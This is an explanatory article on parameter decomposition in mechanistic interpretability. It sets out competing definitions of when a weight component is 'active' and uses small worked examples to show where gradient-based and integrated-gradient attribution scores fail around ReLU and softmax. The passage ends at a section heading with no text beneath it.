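# Identifying which neural network parameter components are active on a given input

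## What a parameter component is and when it counts as active

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies which algorithms a trained neural network has learned. Researchers split a network's weights into many parts, called parameter components, and aim for a split in which only a few components matter for any one input. "Matter" can mean several things, and much of the difficulty lies in finding a test for it that takes little enough compute to run and is unlikely to give misleading results.

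Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers, called activations, and multiplies it by a weight matrix, a grid of numbers that stays fixed after training. A nonlinearity usually follows, because without one a stack of layers could do no more than a single matrix. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. GELU, common in language models, is a smooth version of ReLU that lets small negative values partly through. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to one. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, softmax sets how strongly each position in a text draws on other positions, and at the end it turns scores into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The forward pass runs the input through all the layers to produce the output. The backward pass works from the output back to the input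 and computes gradients, which measure how fast the output would change if each weight or activation were changed slightly.

Put all the weights into one long list and the network becomes a single vector, $\theta$, in a space with one dimension per weight. A parameter component is another vector in that space, and the components of a decomposition add up to the original:

$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

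Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, argued that parameter space is the natural place to look for a network's mechanisms. The zero vector does nothing and $\theta$ does everything the network does, so a part of the algorithm should lie somewhere in between. A component can have nonzero entries in several neurons, attention heads or layers at once, so it can capture a mechanism that training has spread across the network. Goodfire, an interpretability company, gives an example in *Paper Summary*, a short account of its 2026 method. A language model's weights may encode that Paris is the capital of France, and on a prompt where this knowledge plays no part, one should be able to remove it from the weights without hurting performance. Biases, the constants that a layer adds after multiplying, could be decomposed in the same way, but Braun and colleagues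 treated them as one component that is always active.

### Rank-one pieces and superposition

The simplest useful component sits inside a single weight matrix and has rank one. It is the outer product of two vectors, $u v^\top$, which means the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $u_i v_j$. Its effect on incoming activations $x$ is easy to follow:

$$(u v^\top)\,x = u\,(v \cdot x)$$

A weight matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces called subcomponents, $W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$. Given activations $x$, a subcomponent $u v^\top$ outputs $(v \cdot x)\,u$, where the dot product $v \cdot x$ measures how far the activations point along $v$. The usual shorthand is that the subcomponent reads along $v$ and writes along $u$, and *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) bases its method on this description.

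Any matrix allows such a sum, in infinitely many ways. Take a small one that maps three inputs to two dimensions:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}$$

The columns $w_1, w_2, w_3$ of $W$ are vectors of equal length in the plane, 120 degrees apart. We can split $W$ by column into three pieces, even though it has rank two. Each piece multiplies one input by the corresponding column. If only the second input is nonzero, the first and third pieces output zero, so deleting them would not change the output of $W$ on this input.

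Singular value decomposition, the standard way to break up a matrix, cannot produce this split. It requires the reading directions to be at right angles to each other, and the writing directions too, which limits the number of pieces to the rank of the matrix, which is two for $W$. One valid choice has its first piece reading along $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ and its second along $(0, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. When only the second input is on, both pieces respond, with readings of $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}$, and neither piece corresponds to a single input. Braun and colleagues argue that neither singular value decomposition nor non-negative matrix factorisation could find the right pieces of such a network, even in principle. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) liken their own method to a singular value decomposition with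 more pieces than the rank allows, in which the choice of pieces depends on what each one causes further downstream.

Representing three inputs in two dimensions is a small example of superposition, in which a network stores or computes more features than a layer has dimensions or neurons. A feature here is some property of the input, such as being written in French. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting interference. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so some of the three arrows must overlap, and reading along one arrow also picks up some of the others. In the example, reading along $w_1$ returns $f_1 - \tfrac12 f_2 - \tfrac12 f_3$, where the $f_i$ are the values of the three inputs. When only the second input is on, at a value of 1, the reading is $-\tfrac12$ instead of 0, and a ReLU corrects it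 to 0. When the first and second are both on at 1, the reading is $\tfrac12$ instead of 1, and a ReLU leaves it at $\tfrac12$.

So the scheme works when features are sparse, meaning that few are on at the same time, and a nonlinearity then removes interference. Shi and colleagues show how much the nonlinearity contributes in an even smaller case, with two features in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of their variance, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Most parameter components will therefore pick up some interference on most inputs, and whether it reaches the output depends on the nonlinearities.

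The more common approach splits up activations rather than weights. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. A transcoder uses a similar sum to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can replace that layer. Researchers have found many interpretable features with both, but as Cao and colleagues point out, finding a feature in the activations does not reveal which weights create it or use it. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) add that a transcoder has its own architecture, usually much wider than the layer it replaces, and may therefore learn computations that the original network could not carry out. Parameter components avoid this problem because any combination of them is a set of weights that the original architecture can run. The two approaches overlap, however. Cao and colleagues show that a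 transcoder can be rewritten as a special case of parameter decomposition, and they use activations to choose among the many possible ways of splitting a matrix.

### Four meanings of "active"

The weights alone do not favour one split into components over another, so choosing a split requires a further criterion. The guiding idea is that a good split leaves most components inactive on most inputs. Which splits qualify depends on how "inactive" is defined.

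Under the weakest definition, a component is active when it reads something from the activations. For a subcomponent, this means $v \cdot x$ is nonzero. The 2026 paper by Bushnaq and colleagues uses a rescaled version, the subcomponent activation $\lVert u \rVert (v \cdot x)$, because doubling $v$ and halving $u$ leaves their product unchanged, so $v \cdot x$ alone has no fixed scale. This test is local and takes almost no compute, but it counts far too many subcomponents as active. A subcomponent can read strongly and still write into a direction that later layers don't use, or into a neuron that ReLU sets to zero.

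In a second sense, a component is active if the output is sensitive to it. The gradient score (the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, dotted with the component) uses a backward pass to estimate how fast the output would change if the component grew or shrank slightly. Unlike the first test, it accounts for everything downstream of the component, but only for very small changes to the component.

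In the third sense, a component is active on an input if removing it changes the network's output. This is tested by running the network again with weights $\theta - P_c$, which deletes the component and keeps all the others. Cao and colleagues define a component's effect in this way, except that they measure the change in a feature later in the network. Researchers call multiplying a component by a number between 0 and 1 ablation, and removal is the case where that number is 0. The test is direct, but it requires one forward pass per component for each input, so testing 10,000 subcomponents on a single input takes 10,000 forward passes.

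All three tests judge components one at a time. The fourth judges a set: the active components are those that one has to keep, given that everything outside the set should be removable. Braun and colleagues begin with a loose version. Let $s_c(x)$ be 1 if component $c$ is active on input $x$ and 0 if it is not. Build a new weight vector from the active components alone and require the same output:

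$$\kappa(x) = \sum_c s_c(x)\,P_c, \qquad f(x \mid \kappa(x)) \approx f(x \mid \theta)$$

Here $f(x \mid \theta)$ stands for the network's output on $x$ with weights $\theta$, and the number of active components should be far smaller than $C$. Braun and colleagues then tighten this. If the inactive components really play no part, it should also be possible to remove only some of them, or to remove them partly, in any combination. They express this with ablation curves. Each component gets a multiplier $\gamma_c(x,t)$ that starts at 1 when $t = 0$ and moves, without ever turning back, to $s_c(x)$ when $t = 1$. At every point along the way the output must stay the same:

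$$\kappa(x,t) = \sum_c \gamma_c(x,t)\,P_c, \qquad f(x \mid \kappa(x,t)) \approx f(x \mid \theta) \quad \text{for all } t \in [0,1]$$

An active component's multiplier stays at 1. Each inactive component's multiplier decreases from 1 to 0 on its own schedule, and the condition must hold for every possible set of schedules. One set might remove the first inactive component before changing the second, while another might reduce all of them together.

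A mask is the full list of multipliers in one forward pass. Any mask that keeps the active components at 1 and sets each inactive one between 0 and 1 lies on some permitted curve, because a curve can go straight from all ones to that mask and then straight to the end. The strict definition therefore requires the output to stay unchanged over an entire box of masks, with one dimension for each inactive component. The loose definition tests only one corner of the box. With 20 inactive components, the box has more than a million corners, in addition to the partial ablations in its interior. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), a follow-up to the work of Braun and colleagues, generalizes this box by letting each multiplier take any value from $g_c(x)$ to 1. The causal importance $g_c(x)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1 that predicts how far one can ablate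 the subcomponent.

### Why the loose version fails

The loose version has a serious defect, for which Braun and colleagues give a counterexample. Train a collection of separate expert networks with the same architecture as the original, each good at one of the original's tasks, and call their weight vectors $P_1$ to $P_{C-1}$. They need have nothing to do with how the original network works. Then define one last component as whatever is left over:

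$$P_C = \theta - (P_1 + \dots + P_{C-1})$$

The components now sum exactly to the original weights, no matter how arbitrary the experts were. On any input, the one relevant expert is enough to match the original network's performance. By the loose standard, this decomposition is close to ideal because only one component is active on each input, but it contains no information about the network's mechanisms.

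The strict version rejects this false decomposition because it also tests multipliers between 0 and 1. Suppose the first expert is the active component and we scale all the others by the same multiplier $m$. Since the others add up to $\theta - P_1$, the network's weights become $P_1 + m(\theta - P_1)$, a point on the straight line between the expert and the original network. The output is right at both ends of the line, but the points in between are blends of two unrelated networks, and there is no reason to expect such a blend to compute anything sensible. Other masks do even worse, such as those that switch on the remainder and leave the other experts off.

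Bushnaq and colleagues take the same construction to an extreme in their 2026 paper. For each training input, they create a component that reproduces the original output on that input, and then they add a remainder. The result is a lookup table of the training data, which they note can be built without examining the network's internals. Their main reason for insisting on the strict version, however, is that it lets explanations of different inputs be combined. Suppose we keep both the components active on one input and those active on another. For the first input, adding the second group only switches some inactive components back on, which is another corner of that input's box. The same holds in reverse, so the combined set still gives the right output on both inputs. This fails with a lookup table, so accounts of single prompts can't be combined into an account of the whole network.

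The two versions also differ when components cancel each other out. Suppose a network has a single weight of 1, split into components of 1, 5 and −5. On an input of 1, the output is 1. Deleting the second and third components together leaves the output at 1, so the loose version can count both as inactive. Deleting only the second changes the output to −4. The strict version counts all three components as active, even though one would be enough, so a method that searches for few active components will avoid this split.

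Redundancy causes the opposite problem, and here the strict definition itself is at fault. Suppose either of two components can do the same job alone. Removing just one changes nothing, so neither counts as active under the third test, although removing both would destroy the output. The strict definition keeps one but does not determine which, and a method that minimizes the number of active components will discard the other. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) demonstrated the problem with a small transformer trained to copy a number. During training, they randomly switched off one or the other of its two attention layers, so it learned to copy in both. Either layer could then make the final softmax give the right answer. When they applied a method that decomposes only the weights relevant to chosen inputs, the active set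 missed many of the attention subcomponents.

Vigouroux and Sharkey check for hidden duplicates by removing a component from the full network and, separately, from the active set alone. If the component has a duplicate outside the active set, the first removal should be harmless and the second harmful. In a language model, they found preliminary signs of duplicates among the components for CSS, the language that sets the style of web pages, but none for two short memorised Python phrases. The check only works on a small share of components, so this is weak evidence both for duplicates in the CSS case and against them in the Python case. Duplicates matter to anyone trying to erase a fact from a model, because an overlooked copy would preserve the fact.

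Related questions arise for circuits, the subnetworks that carry out a given task. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that certify a circuit over a continuous range of interventions instead of a sample of them, and distinguishes four grades of minimality. One grade requires that every part of the circuit is necessary, and another that no smaller circuit would work. If two components are interchangeable, each one alone is minimal in both senses, so minimality doesn't determine which of them the network "really" uses.

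A definition of "active" can also be too strict. In a network with superposition, each inactive component may contribute a small amount of interference that is harmless by itself. Some mask in the box may keep only the interference that pushes the output in one direction, and the sum can then change the result. Taken literally, the strict definition would reject a decomposition that most people would accept. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) concede that there is no satisfying rule for how much robustness to require. They suggest considering the ablations one would realistically perform when studying or editing the model, which is reasonable advice, though it makes "active" depend partly on what the investigator plans to do.

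### Three aims and one assumption

A definition of "active" is not enough to determine a decomposition. If the entire network is treated as one component, it passes the strict test trivially, because nothing is inactive. Braun and colleagues therefore set three aims. The components should sum to the original weights (faithfulness, or parameter-faithfulness in later papers), as few as possible should be active on any input (minimality), and each should involve as little computational machinery as possible (simplicity). The single giant component fails on simplicity. Making every weight its own component satisfies faithfulness and simplicity, but a typical input then needs a great many components. Later work by the same group lists the strict ablation condition as a fourth aim, mechanistic faithfulness, which requires every subset that contains the active components to reproduce the output.

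The three aims are based on the principle of minimum description length, under which the best description of the data is the shortest. The description must record which components are active on each input and how strongly. With 1,024 components, naming one takes 10 bits. If recording a strength takes another 8, two active rank-one pieces take 36 bits as separate components but 26 when merged into one rank-two component, because a single name covers both. The merged component also takes 26 bits on inputs that need only one of the pieces, where a separate component would take 18. With these numbers, merging shortens the total description if both pieces are active on more than four ninths of the inputs that use either. A component can therefore have a rank above one or extend over several matrices if its parts nearly always work together. For this reason, the later methods find rank-one subcomponents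 first and leave the grouping for later.

All of this presupposes that a network's mechanisms combine by addition in parameter space, which Braun and colleagues call the assumption of parameter linearity. It is a stronger assumption than it looks, since adding weights is not the same as adding effects. Consider two layers without a nonlinearity, where the first multiplies by $B$ and the second by $A$, and two mechanisms that each own a part of both matrices, so that $A = A_1 + A_2$ and $B = B_1 + B_2$. On an input that needs only the first mechanism, ablate the second to a multiplier $m$. The output is

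$$A_1 B_1 x + m\,(A_1 B_2 + A_2 B_1)\,x + m^2 A_2 B_2\,x$$

For this to stay constant as $m$ runs from 0 to 1, the second and third terms must both vanish. That means the second mechanism must output zero on this input, and neither mechanism's output may depend on the other's. In a real network, a later nonlinearity can help by removing small remainders, as ReLU did in the three-arrow example.

Whether trained networks are built this way is an empirical question. The assumption has theoretical support, since the existing constructions for computing in superposition add their mechanisms linearly and satisfy the strict condition up to an error about as large as the noise that superposition adds to the output. Braun and colleagues call this support tentative, but they also found that the assumption held approximately in the small networks they studied. Checking it directly would mean running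 the network with every mask in the box for every input, which would take too much computation even for small models. They used the gradient score instead, so its errors could affect their finding.

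## A single ReLU neuron: how the gradient score works and when it misleads

The gradient score saves compute by assuming that the output changes in a straight line as a component shrinks. For a network with a single output $f$, it treats the gradient as if it held all the way to the removal of the component:

$$f(x \mid \theta - P_c) \approx f(x \mid \theta) - A_c(x), \qquad A_c(x) = \nabla_\theta f(x \mid \theta) \cdot P_c$$

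A score of 2 means that deleting the component should lower the output by about 2, and a negative score means that deleting it should raise the output. Computing the gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass, after which each component's score takes only a dot product.

For a rank-one piece $u v^\top$ of a weight matrix $W$, the score splits into two factors. Let $a$ be the activations that enter the matrix and $z = Wa$ the result. The backward pass computes the derivatives $d_i = \partial f / \partial z_i$, which together form the backward signal $d$. The weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies $a_j$ and adds the product to $z_i$, so the output changes at the rate $d_i a_j$ as this weight grows. The gradient for the whole matrix is therefore the outer product $d a^\top$, and its dot product with the piece is

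$$\sum_{i,j} d_i a_j\, u_i v_j = (u \cdot d)(v \cdot a)$$

The factor $v \cdot a$ is what the piece reads on the forward pass, and $u \cdot d$ is how fast the output changes when $z$ moves along the direction the piece writes to. A transformer applies the same matrix at every position in the text, so the score is the sum of $(v \cdot a)(u \cdot d)$ over positions.

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) describe two ways weights can go unused on an input, and each makes one factor zero. The weights may read from a direction orthogonal to the activations, which makes $v \cdot a$ zero, or they may feed only ReLU neurons that are off, which makes $u \cdot d$ zero. Braun and colleagues point out that the two vectors swap roles on the backward pass, where the gradient enters along $u$ and leaves along $v$. They expect components to align with activations on one side and gradients on the other, and so to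 exclude directions that carry no activation or have no downstream effect.

Most networks have many outputs, and a component has a separate score for each. Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), combines the scores for $n$ outputs by taking their root mean square:

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{o=1}^{n}\bigl(\nabla_\theta f_o(x \mid \theta)\cdot P_c\bigr)^2}$$

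Squaring keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling. A component with scores of 3 and −3 on two outputs gets a combined score of 3, whereas a plain sum would give 0. But squaring also removes the signs, so the combined score doesn't show in which direction the outputs would move.

A larger problem is compute. A backward pass yields the gradient of a single number, so the formula needs one pass per output. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed in 2026 has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, so scoring one prediction this way would take 50,277 backward passes. Braun and colleagues suggest that stochastic sources, a technique from physics, might reduce this to one. One would multiply each output by +1 or −1 at random, add up the results and run a single backward pass on the total. On average, the square of the resulting score equals the sum of the squared scores for the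 individual outputs, because the cross terms average to zero, but any single estimate is noisy.

### Two pieces of one neuron

A single neuron is enough to make the score go wrong. Take one with two inputs and no bias,

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot a), \qquad w = (2, -1)$$

and split its weights into $P_1 = (2, 0)$ and $P_2 = (0, -1)$. The piece $P_1$ pushes the neuron on and $P_2$ pushes it off. The table compares what happens on two inputs when we delete the pieces. For a joint deletion, the score is the sum of the two separate scores.

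| Input | Output | Deleted | New output | Actual fall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | $P_1$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | $P_2$ | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | both | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | $P_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | $P_2$ | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On input (1, 1), the sum inside the ReLU is $2 - 1 = 1$. The neuron is on, so the ReLU has a slope of 1 and each piece's score equals its contribution to the sum. The score for $P_2$ is correct, but the score for $P_1$ is twice as large as it should be. Subtracting $P_1$'s score of 2 from $y$ gives −1, but a ReLU never outputs a negative number, so deleting $P_1$ only lowers $y$ to 0. If we shrink $P_1$ gradually, $y$ falls steadily until $P_1$ is half its original size, then stays at 0. The ranking is also wrong, because $P_1$'s score is twice the size of $P_2$'s even though deleting either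 one changes $y$ by 1.

The error on input (1, 3) is worse. The sum is $2 - 3 = -1$, so the neuron is off, the slope is 0, and both scores are 0. Yet deleting $P_2$ raises the output from 0 to 2, because $P_2$ was keeping the sum negative. The gradient doesn't reflect this because it only measures the effect of tiny changes, and the output stays at 0 until $P_2$ has shrunk by more than a third.

The strict definition of "active", under which the output must stay the same however we scale the inactive components between 0 and 1, gives the right answer here. With multipliers $m_1$ and $m_2$, the output on this input is

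$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 m_1 - 3 m_2)$$

If $P_2$ stays whole, then $2m_1 - 3$ is at most −1, so $y$ is 0 whatever we do to $P_1$. If we don't require $P_2$ to stay whole, we can choose $m_1 = 1$ and $m_2 = 0$, which gives $y = 2$. The smallest set that passes is therefore $P_2$ alone. Picking components by gradient score can't find this set, because both pieces score zero. Deleting both pieces together doesn't reveal it either, because the output stays at 0.

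Only one of the cancelling pieces is active here, whereas both were active when a single weight was split into 1, 5 and −5. Deleting $P_1$ alone pushes the sum further below zero, so the ReLU still outputs zero.

The same reasoning applies to any piece of a ReLU neuron. If the neuron's sum is $z$ and the piece contributes $p$, deleting the piece changes the sum to $z - p$. The score is $p$ if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. It is exact when $z$ and $z - p$ are on the same side of zero. If the deletion turns the neuron off, the output falls by only $z$, so the score is too large by $p - z$. If the deletion turns the neuron on, the output rises by $z - p$, but the score is 0.

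A zero score for an off neuron can be correct. If a bias of −3 held this neuron off instead of $P_2$, deleting $P_1$ would change nothing, so its score should be 0. The score misses components that suppress neurons, and how much this matters depends on how often a network suppresses them with weights rather than biases.

A smooth nonlinearity such as GELU doesn't solve the problem. GELU's slope at −1 is about −0.083, so on input (1, 3), $P_2$ would get a score of 0.25. This implies that deleting $P_2$ lowers the output slightly, but deleting it raises the output by about 2.1, so the score has the wrong sign and the wrong size.

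### When the score is exact

The score gives the exact effect of deleting a component if the component lies in a single weight matrix, no downstream ReLU crosses its threshold, and everything else between that matrix and the output is linear. The output then changes linearly as the component's multiplier goes from 1 to 0, so the slope at 1 gives the whole change. A softmax between the matrix and the output violates the last condition, so the score can be inexact even when no ReLU crosses its threshold.

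When a component covers several layers, the score can be wrong even in a fully linear network. Consider two weights in sequence, $A = 3$ and $B = 2$, so that an input of 1 gives an output of $AB = 6$. Let a component own 1 unit of each weight. Deleting it leaves $2 \times 1 = 2$, a fall of 4. The gradient with respect to $A$ is 2 and with respect to $B$ is 3, so the score is 5. Multiplying out shows where the extra 1 comes from:

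$$(A - A_1)(B - B_1) = AB - A_1 B - A B_1 + A_1 B_1$$

The score includes the two middle terms but leaves out the product $A_1 B_1$. Splitting the component into two single-layer pieces doesn't fix this when we delete both. Deleting the piece of $A$ lowers the output by 2 and deleting the piece of $B$ lowers it by 3, as their scores imply, but deleting both lowers it by 4 instead of 5.

In a plain ReLU network with $L$ weight layers and no biases, the gradient scores for one output add up to that output within each layer. The scores of all components therefore add up to $L$ times the output, so they are not shares of it. In the two-weight example, they add up to 12, twice the output of 6.

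In their 2025 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues stopped using gradient scores to identify active components, arguing that the scores are often poor approximations of causal importance and sometimes fail basic sanity checks. Their 2026 method first uses ablation to find the active subcomponents, then uses gradients to estimate how strongly one influences another. It multiplies the earlier subcomponent's activation by the gradient of the later one's activation with respect to it. They acknowledge that this measures the strength of the influence but does not describe the function connecting the two. When several active components feed into the same neuron, as $P_1$ and $P_2$ do, their joint effect depends on whether the sum is above or below the threshold.

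### Integrated gradients

An obvious repair is to measure the gradient at many points between "absent" and "present" and to add up the results. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, developed this idea for a related problem, which is how to divide credit for a prediction among the features of an input. They choose a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and move in a straight line from it to the real input $x$. The integrated gradient for feature $i$ is

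$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + t\,(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses a single ReLU as its motivating example. The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the ordinary gradient is 0, as if $x$ had no effect. The integrated gradient instead averages the gradient along the path from a baseline, here $x = 0$, to the input and multiplies by the distance between them. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integrated gradient is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the full change in output. In general, the integrated gradients for all the input variables add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, a property called completeness.

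Braun and colleagues mention integrated gradients as a possible replacement for their own score. To apply the method to components, we can raise all the multipliers together from 0 to 1. When every multiplier equals $t$, the neuron's sum on input (1, 3) is $2t - 3t = -t$, which is never positive. The gradient is therefore zero along the whole path, and both pieces get a credit of 0, as before.

This failure also occurs on other inputs. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which neurons are on. The gradient therefore keeps the same direction along the path, and the integrated gradients equal the ordinary scores divided by the number of layers. Both methods rank components in the same order, so the extra backward passes don't improve the ranking. Integrated gradients work in the example of Sundararajan and colleagues because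 the constant 1 inside the ReLU lets the path cross the threshold.

The credit for $P_2$ changes if we take a different path, keeping $P_1$ whole and raising only $P_2$ from 0 to 1. The sum is then $2 - 3t$, which is positive until $t = \tfrac23$, so the credit for $P_2$ is $-3 \times \tfrac23 = -2$. This is the exact effect of having $P_2$ in the network, but a single forward pass without $P_2$ gives the same number with less compute. The next table shows how the credits on input (1, 3) depend on the order in which we add the pieces.

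| Path | Credit to $P_1$ | Credit to $P_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| both grow together | 0 | 0 |
| $P_1$ first, then $P_2$ | 2 | −2 |
| $P_2$ first, then $P_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| average of the two orders | 1 | −1 |

All four rows satisfy completeness, because the output is 0 with neither piece and with both. Averaging over all orders is the Shapley–Shubik method from economics, where it is used to divide the cost of a shared project. Sundararajan and colleagues compare it with their own method, integrated gradients, on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley–Shubik gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective, but they object to the amount of computation Shapley–Shubik needs. The number of orders grows factorially, whereas integrated gradients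 need 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

The main argument for the straight line is symmetry. If two variables are interchangeable and have equal values, they should get equal credit, and among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line guarantees this. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line and notes that other paths keep the remaining properties. Symmetry is a sensible requirement for dividing credit, but it has little to do with whether a component is necessary. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, points out that each proof singling out integrated gradients fixes the path in advance. The strict definition of "active" avoids choosing a path by requiring the output to hold along every permitted one.

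*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that when only one variable differs between the two ends of a path, completeness ensures that this variable gets the credit only if the path is monotone, meaning that no variable reverses direction. Suppose we start with $P_1$ alone on input (1, 3), where the output is 2, and end with both pieces, where it is 0. Only $P_2$ differs between the two ends. But if the path first shrinks $P_1$ to zero, then adds $P_2$, and then restores $P_1$, the output's entire drop happens while $P_1$ is shrinking. So $P_1$ gets a credit of −2 and $P_2$ gets zero.

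The other condition is that the gradient exists along the path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that networks with ReLUs need not have a continuous gradient. This usually doesn't affect the integral, because the path crosses a threshold at a single point. But on input (1, 2), the neuron's sum is $2t - 2t = 0$ along the entire straight path, and a ReLU has no defined slope at 0. Software that sets the slope to 0 gives both pieces a credit of 0, while a slope of 1 would give them 2 and −2.

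### Early pruning scores

The gradient score goes back to work on pruning, which makes networks smaller by deleting parts they can do without. In 1988, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without it minus its error with it. Measuring this directly takes a full pass through the training data for each unit. They therefore attached an imaginary multiplier to each unit, with 1 for normal operation and 0 for removal, and used the derivative of the error at 1 to estimate the effect of going to 0. With a component in place of the unit and the output in place of the error, this derivative is the gradient score, apart from its sign:

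$$\left.\frac{\partial}{\partial m_c} f\Bigl(x \,\Big|\, \sum_k m_k P_k\Bigr)\right|_{m = 1} = \nabla_\theta f(x \mid \theta) \cdot P_c$$

In one of their tests, a network had four inputs, one of which predicted the answer perfectly. Averaged over 100 runs, the true relevance of that input was 5.36, and the estimate was 0.46, less than a tenth of the true value. The estimate still ranked that input far ahead of the other three, which was good enough for pruning, where only the order matters. Parameter decomposition needs more than the right order, because a component wrongly scored at zero drops out of the explanation for that input.

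Mozer and Smolensky also found that the choice of error measure can change which unit scores higher. They trained a network in which one hidden unit handled a rule covering fifteen cases and another handled a single exception. With squared error, the estimates were 0.029 for the rule and 0.033 for the exception, which is the wrong order. This happened because the slope of squared error shrinks towards zero as the output approaches its target, and the network had learned the fifteen cases more accurately than the exception. With absolute error, the estimates were 1.49 for the rule and 0.17 for the exception. APD doesn't have this problem because its score is based on the outputs themselves, not on their distance from a target.

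A year later, *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla) applied the idea to single weights and added second derivatives. Training stops near a minimum of the error, where the average gradient over the training data is close to zero, so a first-order estimate would make every weight look dispensable. The gradient of an output on one input need not be close to zero. The paper estimated the damage from deleting a weight $w_k$ as $\tfrac12 h_{kk} w_k^2$, where $h_{kk}$ is the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight. For a network with 2,578 adjustable weights that recognised handwritten digits, the sum of these estimates matched the actual increase in error until about 800 weights, or roughly 30%, had been deleted.

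After that the estimates became less accurate, partly because they ignored the cross terms $h_{jk} w_j w_k$, which describe how the effect of deleting one weight depends on another. Including these would have required a table of about 6.5 million second derivatives. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced the successor method Optimal Brain Surgeon, criticised the omission. The gradient score also omits the cross term in the two-weight example. There the second derivative of the output with respect to either weight alone is zero, and the missing product $A_1 B_1$ comes entirely from the cross term.

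However, second derivatives would not help with the neuron on input (1, 3), because the ReLU is flat around −1 and its derivatives of every order are zero there. Only a change large enough to cross the threshold can show that $P_2$ is active.

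## Saturated attention: gradient scores in language models

Softmax is never completely flat, unlike a ReLU below zero, but it can be so nearly flat that its gradient barely reflects the effect of a large change. Most of the evidence on how much this matters in language models comes from attribution patching. It scores attention heads and neurons rather than learned parameter components, but it uses the same first-order approximation as the gradient score.

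Attribution patching is a shortcut for activation patching, which compares two prompts that differ in one detail. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a bag to someone. The right next word is "Mary", but if Mary is the giver it is "John". One runs the model on the first prompt, overwrites a single activation with its value from the second, and measures how far the output moves. Each such measurement takes a forward pass. Attribution patching estimates the result from the gradient:

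$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot \nabla_a M$$

Here $M$ is a number computed from the output, such as the difference between the model's scores for the two names. The activation is $a$ on the prompt being run and $a'$ on the other prompt. Two forward passes give all the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so a 100-token prompt has 120,000 head outputs to patch. Nanda estimates that the shortcut is about 30,000 times faster than patching them one at a time.

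The gradient score is a special case. If the activation is what a rank-one piece of a weight matrix writes, and we replace it with zero, the estimated change in the output is the gradient score with its sign reversed.

### One attention weight

An attention head gives each position a score, which is the dot product of a query from the current position and a key from the other one. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of a value vector from each position. Suppose there are two positions, with scores of 10 and 0. The first weight and its derivative with respect to its own score are

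$$w_1 = \frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+1} \approx 0.99995, \qquad \frac{\partial w_1}{\partial a_1} = w_1(1-w_1) \approx 0.000045$$

The gradient predicts that lowering the first score from 10 to 0 will reduce the weight by $10 \times 0.000045 = 0.00045$. In fact the two scores are then equal and the weight falls to 0.5, so the prediction is about 1,100 times too small. The error grows quickly with the score:

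| First score | Weight | Predicted fall if the score becomes 0 | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.210 | 0.381 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.033 | 0.493 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00045 | 0.49995 |

The predicted fall is largest at a score of about 1.5. Above that, the score seems to matter less as the head favours the first position more strongly.

In the other direction, the gradient overestimates the change. If both scores start at 0, the slope is 0.25, so the gradient estimate for raising the first score to 10 is a 2.5 increase in its weight. The true increase is 0.5, and no weight can exceed 1. Whether the gradient overestimates or underestimates the change, and by how much, therefore depends on which of the two prompts is used to compute it.

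### AtP\* and its two corrections

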